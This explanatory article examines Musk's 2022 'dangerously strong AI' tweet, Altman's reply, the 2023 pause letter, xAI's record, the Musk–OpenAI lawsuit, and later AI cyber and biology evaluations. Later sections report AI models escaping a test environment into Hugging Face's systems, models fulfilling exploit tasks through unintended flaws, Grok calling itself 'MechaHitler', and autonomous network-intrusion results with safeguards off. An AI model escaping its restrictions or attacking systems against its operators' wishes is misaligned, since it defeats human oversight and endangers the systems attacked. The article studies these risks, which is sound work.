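# Elon Musk's December 2022 tweet that "we are not far from dangerously strong AI"

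## The tweet, Sam Altman's reply and how widely it was quoted

On 3 December 2022 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX and the new owner of Twitter, tweeted, "ChatGPT is scary good. We are not far from dangerously strong AI." OpenAI, which Musk had helped to found in 2015 and had since left, had released the chatbot three days earlier. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on Twitter that he partly agreed, and journalists quoted Musk's second sentence for months afterwards as a warning about artificial intelligence (AI). Musk gave no date for his forecast and did not explain "dangerously strong", so whether he was right depends a good deal on how one interprets his words.

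### ChatGPT's first week

ChatGPT answers typed questions and requests in writing. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and uses them to predict the next words. According to *ChatGPT in society*, an academic review of the issues the chatbot raised, the first version used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model, and OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people judge a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer.

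OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public, free of charge, on Wednesday 30 November 2022. The next day Altman tweeted that there had been "a lot more demand" than expected, as quoted in Bloomberg's *This AI Chatbot Is Blowing People's Minds. Here's What It's Been Writing* (2022). Musk posted his tweet that Saturday. By Sunday night Altman was reporting more than a million users, according to Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT*, and screenshots of the chatbot's work had filled Twitter all weekend. A few days later Roose (2022) called ChatGPT "the best AI chatbot ever released to the general public" in the New York Times column *The brilliance and weirdness of ChatGPT*.

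ChatGPT was also often wrong, and its wrong answers sounded as sure as its correct ones. On Monday 5 December Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's technical questions, temporarily banned answers generated with ChatGPT. The moderators explained that the answers had a high error rate but "typically look like they might be good", and that anyone could produce them with very little effort. The site's reward system made the problem worse, because users earn points when others vote for their contributions and can show those points to employers, as *Stack Overflow temporarily bans AI-generated answers* (2022), a post on the forum MetaFilter, pointed out. Altman tweeted that month that ChatGPT was "incredibly limited" and that it was a mistake to rely on it for anything important, a warning that VentureBeat found surprisingly firm.

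These faults count less against Musk than they might seem to, because only the first of his two sentences is about ChatGPT. The second is about later AI, and people in the industry already expected something much better. *ChatGPT gained 1 million users in under a week* (Mollman, 2022), an article in the business magazine Fortune, quoted Roose's report that Silicon Valley researchers talked about OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, "like it's magic". OpenAI unveiled GPT-4 in March 2023.

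### What Musk and Altman wrote to each other

Musk was probably addressing Altman in the tweet, but the evidence for this is one phrase in a news story published more than four months later. The Associated Press' *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023) reported in April that Musk had "tweeted to OpenAI CEO Sam Altman" that ChatGPT was scary good, which suggests a remark in a conversation more than a free-standing announcement. Fortune had embedded the tweet on 11 December 2022 in an article on Musk's history with OpenAI, with the date and no earlier post above it. Neither outlet identified a post that Musk was answering.

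*ChatGPT has given everyone a glimpse at AI's astounding progress* (Piper, 2022), an article in Vox's Future Perfect newsletter, printed Altman's reply in full and called it "qualified agreement". Altman agreed that dangerously strong AI was close "in the sense of an AI that poses e.g. a huge cybersecurity risk". He also wrote, "i think we could get to real AGI in the next decade", and added that people had to take that risk extremely seriously too. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions differ.

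Altman called the cybersecurity danger close, but said only that AGI could arrive within ten years. He also wrote "e.g.", which means he was giving cybersecurity as only one example of a dangerous strength. His version is still far easier to test than Musk's, because people can look for AI-assisted break-ins and count them.

Around the same time, Altman also made fun of people who thought ChatGPT was already AGI, writing "obviously not close, lol". This is consistent with his reply to Musk, because the joke was about the chatbot then online and the reply was about what might follow it within a decade. In the same tweet he mocked the opposite view, that the approach behind ChatGPT could not go much further, and advised readers to "trust the exponential", which is "flat looking backwards, vertical looking forwards". He meant that in exponential growth each doubling adds more than all the earlier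 ones combined, so past growth always looks small from the present. He gave no argument in the tweet that AI progress would follow such a curve, which was the point in dispute.

Altman continued to say this after the launch. The Decoder's *More OpenAI advances to make ChatGPT seem like a "boring toy"* reported him predicting "scary moments" and "significant disruptions" on the way to AGI, but also benefits large enough to justify them. A reader may reasonably discount some of this, because Altman was selling the technology and warning that his next product would be dangerously powerful also advertised it. Piper acknowledged that people often dismiss such claims as hype, in a field with a history of "summers of optimism followed by winters of dashed hopes", but concluded that ChatGPT showed at least a little substance behind them, perhaps a lot.

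### Three readings of "dangerously strong AI"

The philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in 1980 for the view that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind, as opposed to being a useful tool for studying minds. Later writers have used it more loosely. *Artificial Intelligence in Current Diabetes Management and Prediction*, a medical review, applies it to versatile AI with something close to human consciousness, such as Skynet from the *Terminator* films and C-3PO from *Star Wars*. The review uses "weak AI" for systems that do a single kind of task, such as the chess computer Deep Blue.

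Musk probably didn't mean "strong" in Searle's sense. In that sense a machine either has a mind or lacks one, so it makes little sense to call it dangerously strong. The word "dangerously" suggests he meant powerful, since a program that breaks into hospital computers does the same damage whether or not it is conscious. Altman also took it that way.

The kind of power is still unclear, and three readings are plausible. The misuse reading is that AI would soon give people serious new power to do harm, for example through cyberattacks. Altman's own example fits this reading best. The relevant evidence is uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with an AI model than with ordinary tools such as web search. Researchers can measure it with a capability evaluation, a controlled test of whether a model can do a specified task, here a potentially harmful one. One group gets the model,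 a similar group gets only the web, and both attempt the same task. A wide gap between the groups supports the reading, as do real attacks that the attackers could not have carried out, or not on the same scale, without AI. It counts against the reading if the groups perform equally well, or if criminals with AI achieve only what they achieved before.

Getting a model to produce alarming text is weaker evidence. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, for instance, its testers tried to make the model explain how to produce a dangerous chemical from basic ingredients and kitchen supplies. A test like that can show that the model will give the instructions, but not that a person who follows them will get further than someone using a library.

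On the loss-of-control reading, Musk meant that AI would soon take harmful actions that its operators did not intend. A deployed system that destroyed, leaked or attacked something against its operators' wishes would count, and it would be stronger evidence if the system also concealed what it had done. Ordinary mistakes don't count, because ChatGPT was already making them when it was released. Misbehaviour in a simulated test is weaker evidence, because the experimenters arranged the opportunity. The best evidence against this prediction would be years of heavy use of systems with real freedom to act, without any serious incident of this kind. The lack of such incidents in December 2022 is not evidence against it, because ChatGPT could not even search the internet then, and its operators had very little to lose control of.

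Musk's tweet can also be read as a claim about general intelligence, that AI would soon match or exceed people across most mental work. A high score on one examination is little evidence for that. The evidence would have to show AI matching competent people in many unrelated kinds of work, including long and untidy tasks, and lasting failure at jobs that most people manage would count against the claim. This reading fits Musk's wording least well because it leaves out the word "dangerously". A system could equal people at everything and still do only what well-meaning owners asked of it. Concluding that general ability is dangerous requires a further premise, which Altman evidently accepted when he wrote of the "risk" of AGI.

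The readings could also come true at different times. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues against putting off work on AI risks until machines can do everything a human can, partly because AI has not mastered the tasks humans find easy before the hard ones, as people would expect. If that is right, a model might become very useful to hackers while it still fails at things a ten-year-old can do. The misuse reading could then come true years before the general-intelligence reading, which is roughly the order in Altman's reply.

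### The trouble with "not far"

If Musk had written that dangerously strong AI would exist by the end of 2025, anyone with an agreed definition could have checked on 1 January 2026. Without a deadline, his forecast comes close to claiming that such an AI will exist eventually. One clear case would confirm that claim, but no number of years without such an AI would refute it, because one could still appear the next year.

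"Not far" still gives some indication of timing. Nobody would use it of something a century away, and a reader in 2022 would have understood a few years, perhaps ten or fifteen. The forecast therefore becomes less credible as time passes without a clear case of dangerously strong AI, but this happens gradually, and there is no particular day on which Musk would have had to admit being wrong. Altman's "in the next decade" is easier to test because the decade ends in December 2032. But "could get to" makes the date much less useful, since he could say that it had been possible even if it never happened. In February 2023 Altman hedged twice in one sentence, tweeting that current tools "aren't very scary" but that the world was "potentially not that far away from potentially scary ones", as Fortune (2023) reported.

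The lack of a threshold for "dangerously strong" makes the tweet as hard to judge as the lack of a date does. By March 2023 phone scammers were using AI voice-cloning tools to pose as people's relatives and get money from victims. Musk's wording allows someone who already counts that as dangerously strong AI to declare him right within four months, and it also allows someone who is waiting for a national emergency to put off the verdict indefinitely. The only way to guard against this is to choose a reading and decide what would count for and against it before looking at what happened. Even then, a confirmation is worth more if it came early, since "not far" was the risky part of the forecast.

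### How the press used the quotation

None of the coverage described here gives the tweet's likes or views, so the number of people who saw it on Twitter is unknown. Mollman quoted it in Fortune on 9 December 2022, six days after Musk posted it, in the article about ChatGPT as a rival to web search. Two days later, in *Elon Musk's history with OpenAI*, Mollman (2022) quoted and embedded the tweet, along with Musk's announcement that he had paused OpenAI's access to Twitter's data. Neither article included Altman's reply.

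Mollman wrote a short introduction to the second article and let ChatGPT generate the rest. The chatbot wrote that Musk worried about malicious uses of AI, such as developing weapons or interfering with elections, and about AI surpassing human intelligence and threatening humanity. This is not a reliable explanation of the tweet, because ChatGPT is known to state errors confidently and was summarising Musk's public statements in general.

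Piper's piece for Vox, also from December 2022, is the fullest early account of the exchange because it includes both Musk's tweet and Altman's reply. It also put the tweet in a more serious context than Fortune had. The sentences just before the tweet say that leading technology companies aim to build systems that surpass humans in every respect, with "a real chance of wiping us out if things go wrong". After those sentences, Musk's words read as a warning about general intelligence and loss of control, and the cybersecurity risk Altman mentions seems less serious by comparison.

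Other outlets linked the line to different worries. In January 2023, when New York City's education department banned ChatGPT over cheating, TheBlaze quoted the full tweet in a story about the end of homework. On 5 February, Fortune (2023) used "Dangerously strong A.I." as a subheading directly after a passage where Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that "bad actors" could use AI, which suggests the danger was misuse. The lifestyle magazine Buro 24/7 later quoted both sentences only to show how influential ChatGPT was. The Associated Press quoted "scary good" but left out the forecast, so the tweet read as a compliment.

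On 18 March 2023, Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns that other A.I. developers…*, reported Altman's fear that language models, now that they were getting better at writing computer code, "could be used for offensive cyberattacks". The article then quoted Musk's December tweet and said that Altman had been warning the public just as much, if not more. It did not mention that Altman had replied to that tweet and named the same danger in his reply.

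## Musk's dealings with OpenAI, the 2023 pause letter and his own AI company

Musk had been warning people about AI for eight years when he posted the tweet. In August 2014 he tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and that October he said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developing it was like summoning a demon. Pastis (2023) recalled the remark in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* when Musk launched his own AI company nine years later. The early warnings are probably the best evidence that he meant what he wrote in 2022, because he gave them before OpenAI existed and before he had a chatbot to sell.

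### Founding and leaving OpenAI

Musk, Altman and nine others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Musk has since described it as a counterweight to Google, which he thought had close to a monopoly on AI. The founders announced $1 billion in pledges from Musk and other backers, but far less money arrived, and accounts differ on how much of it came from Musk. In March 2023 he tweeted that he had donated about $100 million. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gives $38 million, and another count puts his contributions from 2016 to 2020 at $44 million.

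Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. The public explanation was that his role conflicted with Tesla's own work on AI. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a ‘jerk’* (Prakash, 2023) cites a different account from the news site Semafor, in which Musk offered to run OpenAI and left when the others refused. Later reporting supports Semafor's account. Early in 2018, Musk proposed to take control, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging OpenAI into Tesla, and his co-founders refused.

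Musk had been willing to have a for-profit arm with himself in charge, which weakens his later complaint that OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose by setting one up. It is much weaker evidence about whether he thought AI was dangerous, since expecting a technology to be dangerous and expecting it to be profitable both give a person more reason to want control of it.

In February 2020 Musk tweeted that he had no control over OpenAI and very little insight into it, and that his confidence in "Dario for safety" was "not high". He meant Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, who left within a year and co-founded the rival company Anthropic. In July 2026 Musk wrote, "I was clearly wrong about Anthropic," according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026), but he was praising the quality of its models and did not mention safety.

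### Musk's other posts of December 2022

The day after the tweet, Musk said he had just learned that OpenAI had access to Twitter's data for training, and that he had paused that access. He wanted to know more about OpenAI's governance and its plans to make money. He had owned Twitter for little more than five weeks, and its data was valuable, so the pause made commercial sense regardless of his views on safety. In another post that month, he called the lack of regulatory oversight of AI a major problem and said he had been asking for safety regulation for over a decade.

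On 16 December Musk replied to a tweet in which Altman said people were coaxing OpenAI's tools into racist and sexist answers and then taking offence at them. Prakash reported that Musk called training AI "to be woke – in other words, lie" a deadly danger. Musk returned to the idea in July 2023, when he said that a politically correct AI would be "incredibly dangerous" and gave the example of HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He seems to have believed that a machine trained to lie might end up doing terrible things, which is an eccentric version of the loss-of-control reading.

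### The pause letter

The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from new technologies. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not do so quickly. They argued that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks to society, and that nobody was planning for it with the necessary care. They described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators could not understand or reliably control, a passage that Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* quoted.

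The pause letter asked for less than the publicity suggested. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that other AI research could continue and that companies could keep selling systems they had already released. It suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in for a model's power, because "more powerful than GPT-4" had no agreed meaning.

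The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell advised on the letter's text and signed it. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed, and by the end of March the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories. The letter had spread on social media before its planned release, and pranksters had added the names of some people who never signed.

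Musk was the letter's most famous signatory, and he had ties to the institute. He had given it $10 million for research grants in 2015 and served as an external adviser, and Reuters reported in March 2023 that his foundation was a main funder. He apparently did not write the letter. The institute said that its staff drafted it with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, and that the other signatories learned of it only when asked to sign.

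Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, whose research the pause letter cited, objected that it dwelt on imaginary future minds and distracted people from harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data. The institute answered that it cared about present harms too and that the two concerns were compatible. They are compatible in principle, but the proposed pause would have done little about present harms because it left every existing system on the market.

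Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, declined to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. In *Time* magazine he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt. The institute's staff conceded part of this in their own answers, writing that the safeguards they wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and that they hoped a pause would help create the political will for them. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time.

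No major laboratory announced a pause. Google said in May 2023 that its next model, Gemini, was still in training, and in December it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. The institute had argued that scientists could stop, citing biologists who halted some experiments on recombinant DNA in the 1970s until they had agreed on rules. But most of those biologists did not work for companies racing one another to market. The institute has since gone further, with a letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. That letter drew over 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety.

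### Why Musk signed while starting a rival

Musk founded xAI on 9 March 2023, 13 days before the date on the letter. The public did not know this when he signed, although a report in February had said he was working on a competitor to OpenAI. He announced the company on 12 July.

Some suspect that Musk wanted his rivals to stand still while he caught up. The letter's terms would have helped him do so. A new company with no model could have spent the six months hiring researchers, buying chips and training anything up to the level of GPT-4, while OpenAI could not have trained a successor. Asked whether a pause would let other countries catch up, the institute replied that six months was too short. xAI's progress suggests that six months would also have been too short for Musk to catch up, though a pause would have narrowed the gap. xAI unveiled its first chatbot, Grok, in November 2023, eight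 months after the company's founding, and by xAI's own published tests the model behind it was weaker than GPT-4.

At the launch of xAI, Musk said that he would pause the development of superintelligent AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it well instead. This is a reasonable explanation of why he went ahead after the pause letter failed, but it can't fully explain why he founded xAI, because he did that before the letter had a chance to fail. He may have expected the letter to fail and signed it to put his view on the record while preparing for development to continue. Other people sign petitions for that reason, but few do so while setting up a competing company.

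Musk continued to warn publicly about AI after the launch. In September 2023 he told US senators that AI could be a great source of good but could also destroy civilisation (Edgerton, 2023, *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword*).

### Grok and xAI's safety record

Musk promised that xAI would be "maximally truth-seeking". By May 2024 the company had dropped its status as a public-benefit corporation, a company committed to a social purpose as well as profit. In July 2025, four days after Musk announced that xAI had significantly improved Grok, the chatbot praised Hitler on X (formerly Twitter) and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI unveiled its next model, Grok 4, the following day.

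xAI launched Grok 4 without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) noted. Leading AI companies usually publish one with a major model, describing how they tested it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what they found. An adviser to xAI said that the company had run such tests, but xAI had not shared the results. Steven Adler, who used to lead safety teams at OpenAI, objected that governments and the public "deserve to know" how companies are handling these risks. xAI published a report on Grok 4 that August, some six weeks after the launch. Fortune also cited a Future of Life Institute assessment that found no major AI company was dealing adequately with the risks of advanced models. Still, xAI lagged behind the industry in publishing safety tests, though one would expect a founder with Musk's history of warnings to lead on safety.

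From December 2025, people used Grok to make sexual deepfakes of women and children from photographs. Lawsuits followed, and regulators around the world began to ask questions. In January, X restricted image generation in Grok's replies to paying subscribers, but anyone could still use it for free in Grok's own app and on its website. People had misused a tool from Musk's company to cause harm, but this did not require a very intelligent model, so it is poor evidence that AI had become "dangerously strong" in any sense that Altman would have recognised.

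Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* on 10 July that Musk would want to be around to see AI even if it turned out badly.

### The lawsuit and the bid

Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case that June and filed a new one in federal court in August. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of taking money he had given to a charity for safe AI and using it to build a business. On 10 February 2025, xAI and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI. Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI gave up its plan to convert to a for-profit. OpenAI's board rejected the offer within days.

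In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) called the offer a "sham bid" and accused Musk of trying to seize the lead in AI "not for humanity but for Elon Musk". OpenAI was his opponent in the lawsuit and had as much money at stake as he did, but some evidence from the case supports its accusation. Asked at trial whether xAI had trained Grok on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation, Musk answered "Partly" and said the practice was common among AI companies. However, in April 2026 he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity. Money was therefore probably not his only motive, although a large enough award would also have hurt a competitor.

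The trial began in Oakland at the end of April 2026. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled that the risk of human extinction was outside its scope, so it did not provide the public examination of AI's dangers that some people had hoped for. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their finding was advisory, but the judge accepted it at once and told the court she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", as Fortune (2026) reported.

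The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit and did not rule on the accusations, as The Decoder (2026) pointed out. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made the same point to the Daily Journal, adding that the evidence of a breach of charitable trust was "quite strong in our favor". OpenAI's lawyers argued throughout that Musk was using the courts to slow a rival, which the verdict also left unresolved. Musk denied it, but the timing of his filings did little to dispel the idea, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

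Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Swift (2026) reported on 26 May, in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, that Musk's lawyers were preparing for the appeal and for a possible second phase of the trial, on antitrust claims. xAI has separately accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. A court dismissed that case, and xAI appealed in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

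### A forecast with a date

Musk has sometimes made more precise predictions than the one in the tweet. In March 2024 he wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year", and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. The first deadline passed at the end of 2025. By then AI had matched the best human contestants in some mathematics and programming competitions, but it still failed at a great deal of ordinary work. The Center for AI Safety described a benchmark of real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and video game development, on which the best AI agent could complete only 2.5%. Musk was wrong on any natural understanding of "smarter than any single human", though he could say that intelligence and usefulness at work are different things.

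The second deadline is still in the future, but Musk has already postponed it. In July 2026 he guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in "roughly five years", or about 2031. That is about two years later than the date he gave a little over two years earlier. The delay is a reason to discount his sense of timing, including in the tweet, if "not far" is taken to mean a year or so. It counts for less against the tweet if the danger he meant was misuse, which does not require AI to be smarter than everyone.

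### "Join the club"

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. It forecast a total of $28.5 trillion for the markets open to it, 93% of it from AI. Musk spoke to *The Economist* on 20 July, a little over five weeks after the share sale.

Musk was cheerful in the interview. According to the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he expected an "age of amazing abundance" and thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten years. The interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, reminded him that he had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. Musk said the risk was "not zero" but did not repeat the figure, and when pressed he talked about the heat death of the universe. He said that since he could not stop AI, his philosophy was "Let's enjoy the ride". He also admitted that he had unintentionally helped to speed AI up by founding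 OpenAI, and said one could be sad about this "or join the club, I suppose".

Musk's remark about a stop button is more significant because it shows that he had changed his mind about whether a pause was desirable. In 2023 he had said that he would pause advanced AI if he could. Now he said that at times he thought people probably shouldn't press a stop button even if they had one, because the most likely outcome was abundance. Believing that advanced AI is inevitable might explain why someone would stop asking for a pause, but not why they would turn down one that worked.

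Musk still wanted some safeguards, and he proposed that leading AI companies hold regular calls about safety and give competitors a week or two to examine each new model before release (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). The government would step in only if a company ignored a problem that others had found. xAI would gain from this arrangement because it would see models early from Anthropic, which Musk considered the leader. Six large companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, already share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum. They don't share unreleased models, and xAI was not a member.

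The day after the interview, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) treated the news as a rebuttal of Musk's optimism. That is a little unfair, since he could not have known about the incident, but it does appear to have affected him. By mid-September he was saying that AI could clearly be extremely dangerous and that the Hugging Face incident was serious, according to a Chinese news summary, 观点新媒体's *马斯克谈AI危险性 建议竞品厂商互相测试对方模型* (2026). He added that any sufficiently intelligent model seemed to want to escape its restrictions, warned of what would happen if AI took over military systems, and again urged rival companies to test one another's models as soon as possible.

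None of this slowed his company down. In August, *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) relayed a report that Musk had told employees that AI would inevitably become impossible to control, so SpaceX had to build it first. Landymore asked why it would matter who built it if nobody could control it. Musk could answer that the builder chooses how to train a system before losing control of it, and that a truthful system would treat people better. If that was his reasoning, Grok's record up to then gave it little support.

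### Sincerity and self-interest

The main evidence for Musk's sincerity is how early he began warning about AI. He gave the same warning in 2014, to the senators in 2023, and again in September 2026, when his company had more to lose from public alarm about AI than ever before. Altman, who had little reason to be generous, called him "a jerk" in a March 2023 interview but also said, "I think he does really care".

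The case against him rests on his actions. He tried to take over OpenAI before he left it. He later founded a competitor and, less than a month after that, signed a letter asking others to stop training their best models. He then sued OpenAI, the market leader, and tried to buy it. He became less enthusiastic about stopping AI as his own AI business grew, and nearly every measure he has proposed would have hurt his rivals more than him.

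I would not be surprised if both were true, and a person with both motives would probably have behaved much as Musk did.

 

Neither case settles whether the tweet was right. Musk could have been sincere and still wrong about how close the danger was, as he was about 2025, and a financial stake would not necessarily have made him wrong. Motives matter most when readers have only the speaker's word to go on, and Musk's tweet offered no argument that anyone could check. But researchers can test what AI models are able to do, whatever his motives.

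## What tests and expert judgements show about dangerous AI since 2022

A capability evaluation can show that a model is able to do something under set conditions, but not that anyone will come to harm, which also depends on whether somebody wants to cause harm, can get the model to help and finds a victim with weak defences. Failures are harder to interpret than successes, because a model that fails to break into a test network might have succeeded with more time or better instructions. Testers also often switch off the safeguards that make public models refuse dangerous requests, because they want to measure the model's underlying ability. A high score may therefore belong to a version that ordinary customers never get.

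### Software flaws and break-ins

AI models were poor at hacking when Musk posted the tweet and for some time afterwards. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) that the best models of two years earlier "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks". Models from 2022 and 2023 can hardly have been better, so Musk was forecasting an ability that ChatGPT did not have.

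Many software flaws do nothing worse than crash a program until somebody works out how to turn them into an attack, known as an exploit. This is slow work even for specialists. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could do it, using 898 real flaws: 520 in application software, 185 in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. For each flaw, the model received the program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. The model then had two hours to make the program run unauthorised code. To prove success, it had to retrieve a secret string that it could reach only by running such code, and an AI judge checked that it had used the intended flaw.

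| Model | Tasks solved, standard defences off | Share of 898 | Still solved, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 157 | 17% | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 120 | 13% | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 54 | 6% | 3 |

The other four models solved 15 tasks or fewer each, and none of their exploits worked once the researchers turned the defences on.

The researchers gave Mythos Preview a flaw to exploit, and most real systems run at least some of the defences that were off in the main test, so its score of 17% does not mean it would break into 17% of the computers it attacked. With those defences on, it scored 5%. In other ways the test understates what the models can do. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, so the highest possible score is unknown. Each model had one attempt per task, and Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits when the researchers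 extended the time limit to six hours. It also retrieved the secret string 69 more times through a flaw other than the one supplied, and these cases did not count even though the difference would not matter to a victim.

Attackers can also accept a low success rate if failures are cheap. GPT-5.5's attempts cost an estimated $35 each on average, or roughly $260 per working exploit with the defences off. However, when Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's ordinary safety filters, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits. They used their standard instructions, whereas a criminal would presumably try to trick the filters.

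Newer models score much higher on ExploitGym. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 42.4% for that model and 30.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 42.4% is not directly comparable with the 17% in the table, because OpenAI removed the time limit. VPN Central's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster* gives OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.5 as 25.95%, about twice what the academic test found for the same model. A rise from 26% to 42% is therefore a fairer estimate of the progress, and is still large for a single year.

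Old flaws may also have appeared in a model's training data, which makes them a weaker test. To avoid this problem, OpenAI built a small test from 20 serious browser flaws dating from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% under looser limits. During the test, GPT-6 Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

After exploiting one flaw, an intruder usually has to get from machine to machine through a company's network. The AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can do this on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step range that the institute thought would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. But that network was small and weakly defended, and the institute said it could not be sure the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

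By December the institute had built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). However, the safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Alert staff at a real company might have caught the intrusion.

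OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra and rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's rules, a model can earn this rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Both abilities are very close to the "huge cybersecurity risk" that Altman named in his reply to Musk.

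OpenAI benefits when people think its models are powerful, but the rating also had drawbacks for the company. It launched GPT-6 Astra with restrictions that stop customers from using it for advanced security work, and warned that the extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks. Irregular, an outside company that tested the model with OpenAI, also found a big improvement. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest group.

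None of these tests measured uplift by comparing people with and without AI. This matters less for cybersecurity, because if a model can take over a network without human help, someone who knows nothing about hacking gains all of that ability by asking, provided the model complies with the request.

Safeguards are supposed to make a model refuse dangerous requests, but they do little for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, and the gap later narrowed. The institute cautioned that they might not keep up with the leading models' more recent jumps in ability. If they do, the safeguards on the leading models give defenders a head start of only months.

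### Biology

The evidence that AI helps people do dangerous biology is much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and let the other 77 also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

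Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). However, more people in the AI group reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have helped substantially or hindered slightly.

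The result was poor partly because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Laboratory work also depends on manual skills that are easier to learn from a video than from text, and participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Leading models had already outscored experts on written biology tests, so such tests are a poor guide to what a beginner can do in the lab with a model's help.

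Developers had nevertheless tightened their biological safeguards by then. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025, and OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent in July. Both companies called this a precaution and said they lacked firm proof that the models had reached a dangerous level of capability. Needless refusals do far less harm than an epidemic would, and the trial does not show that the companies were wrong to be cautious. It had too few successes to rule out a doubling of the success rate, tested only beginners, and used models that are now more than a year out of date.

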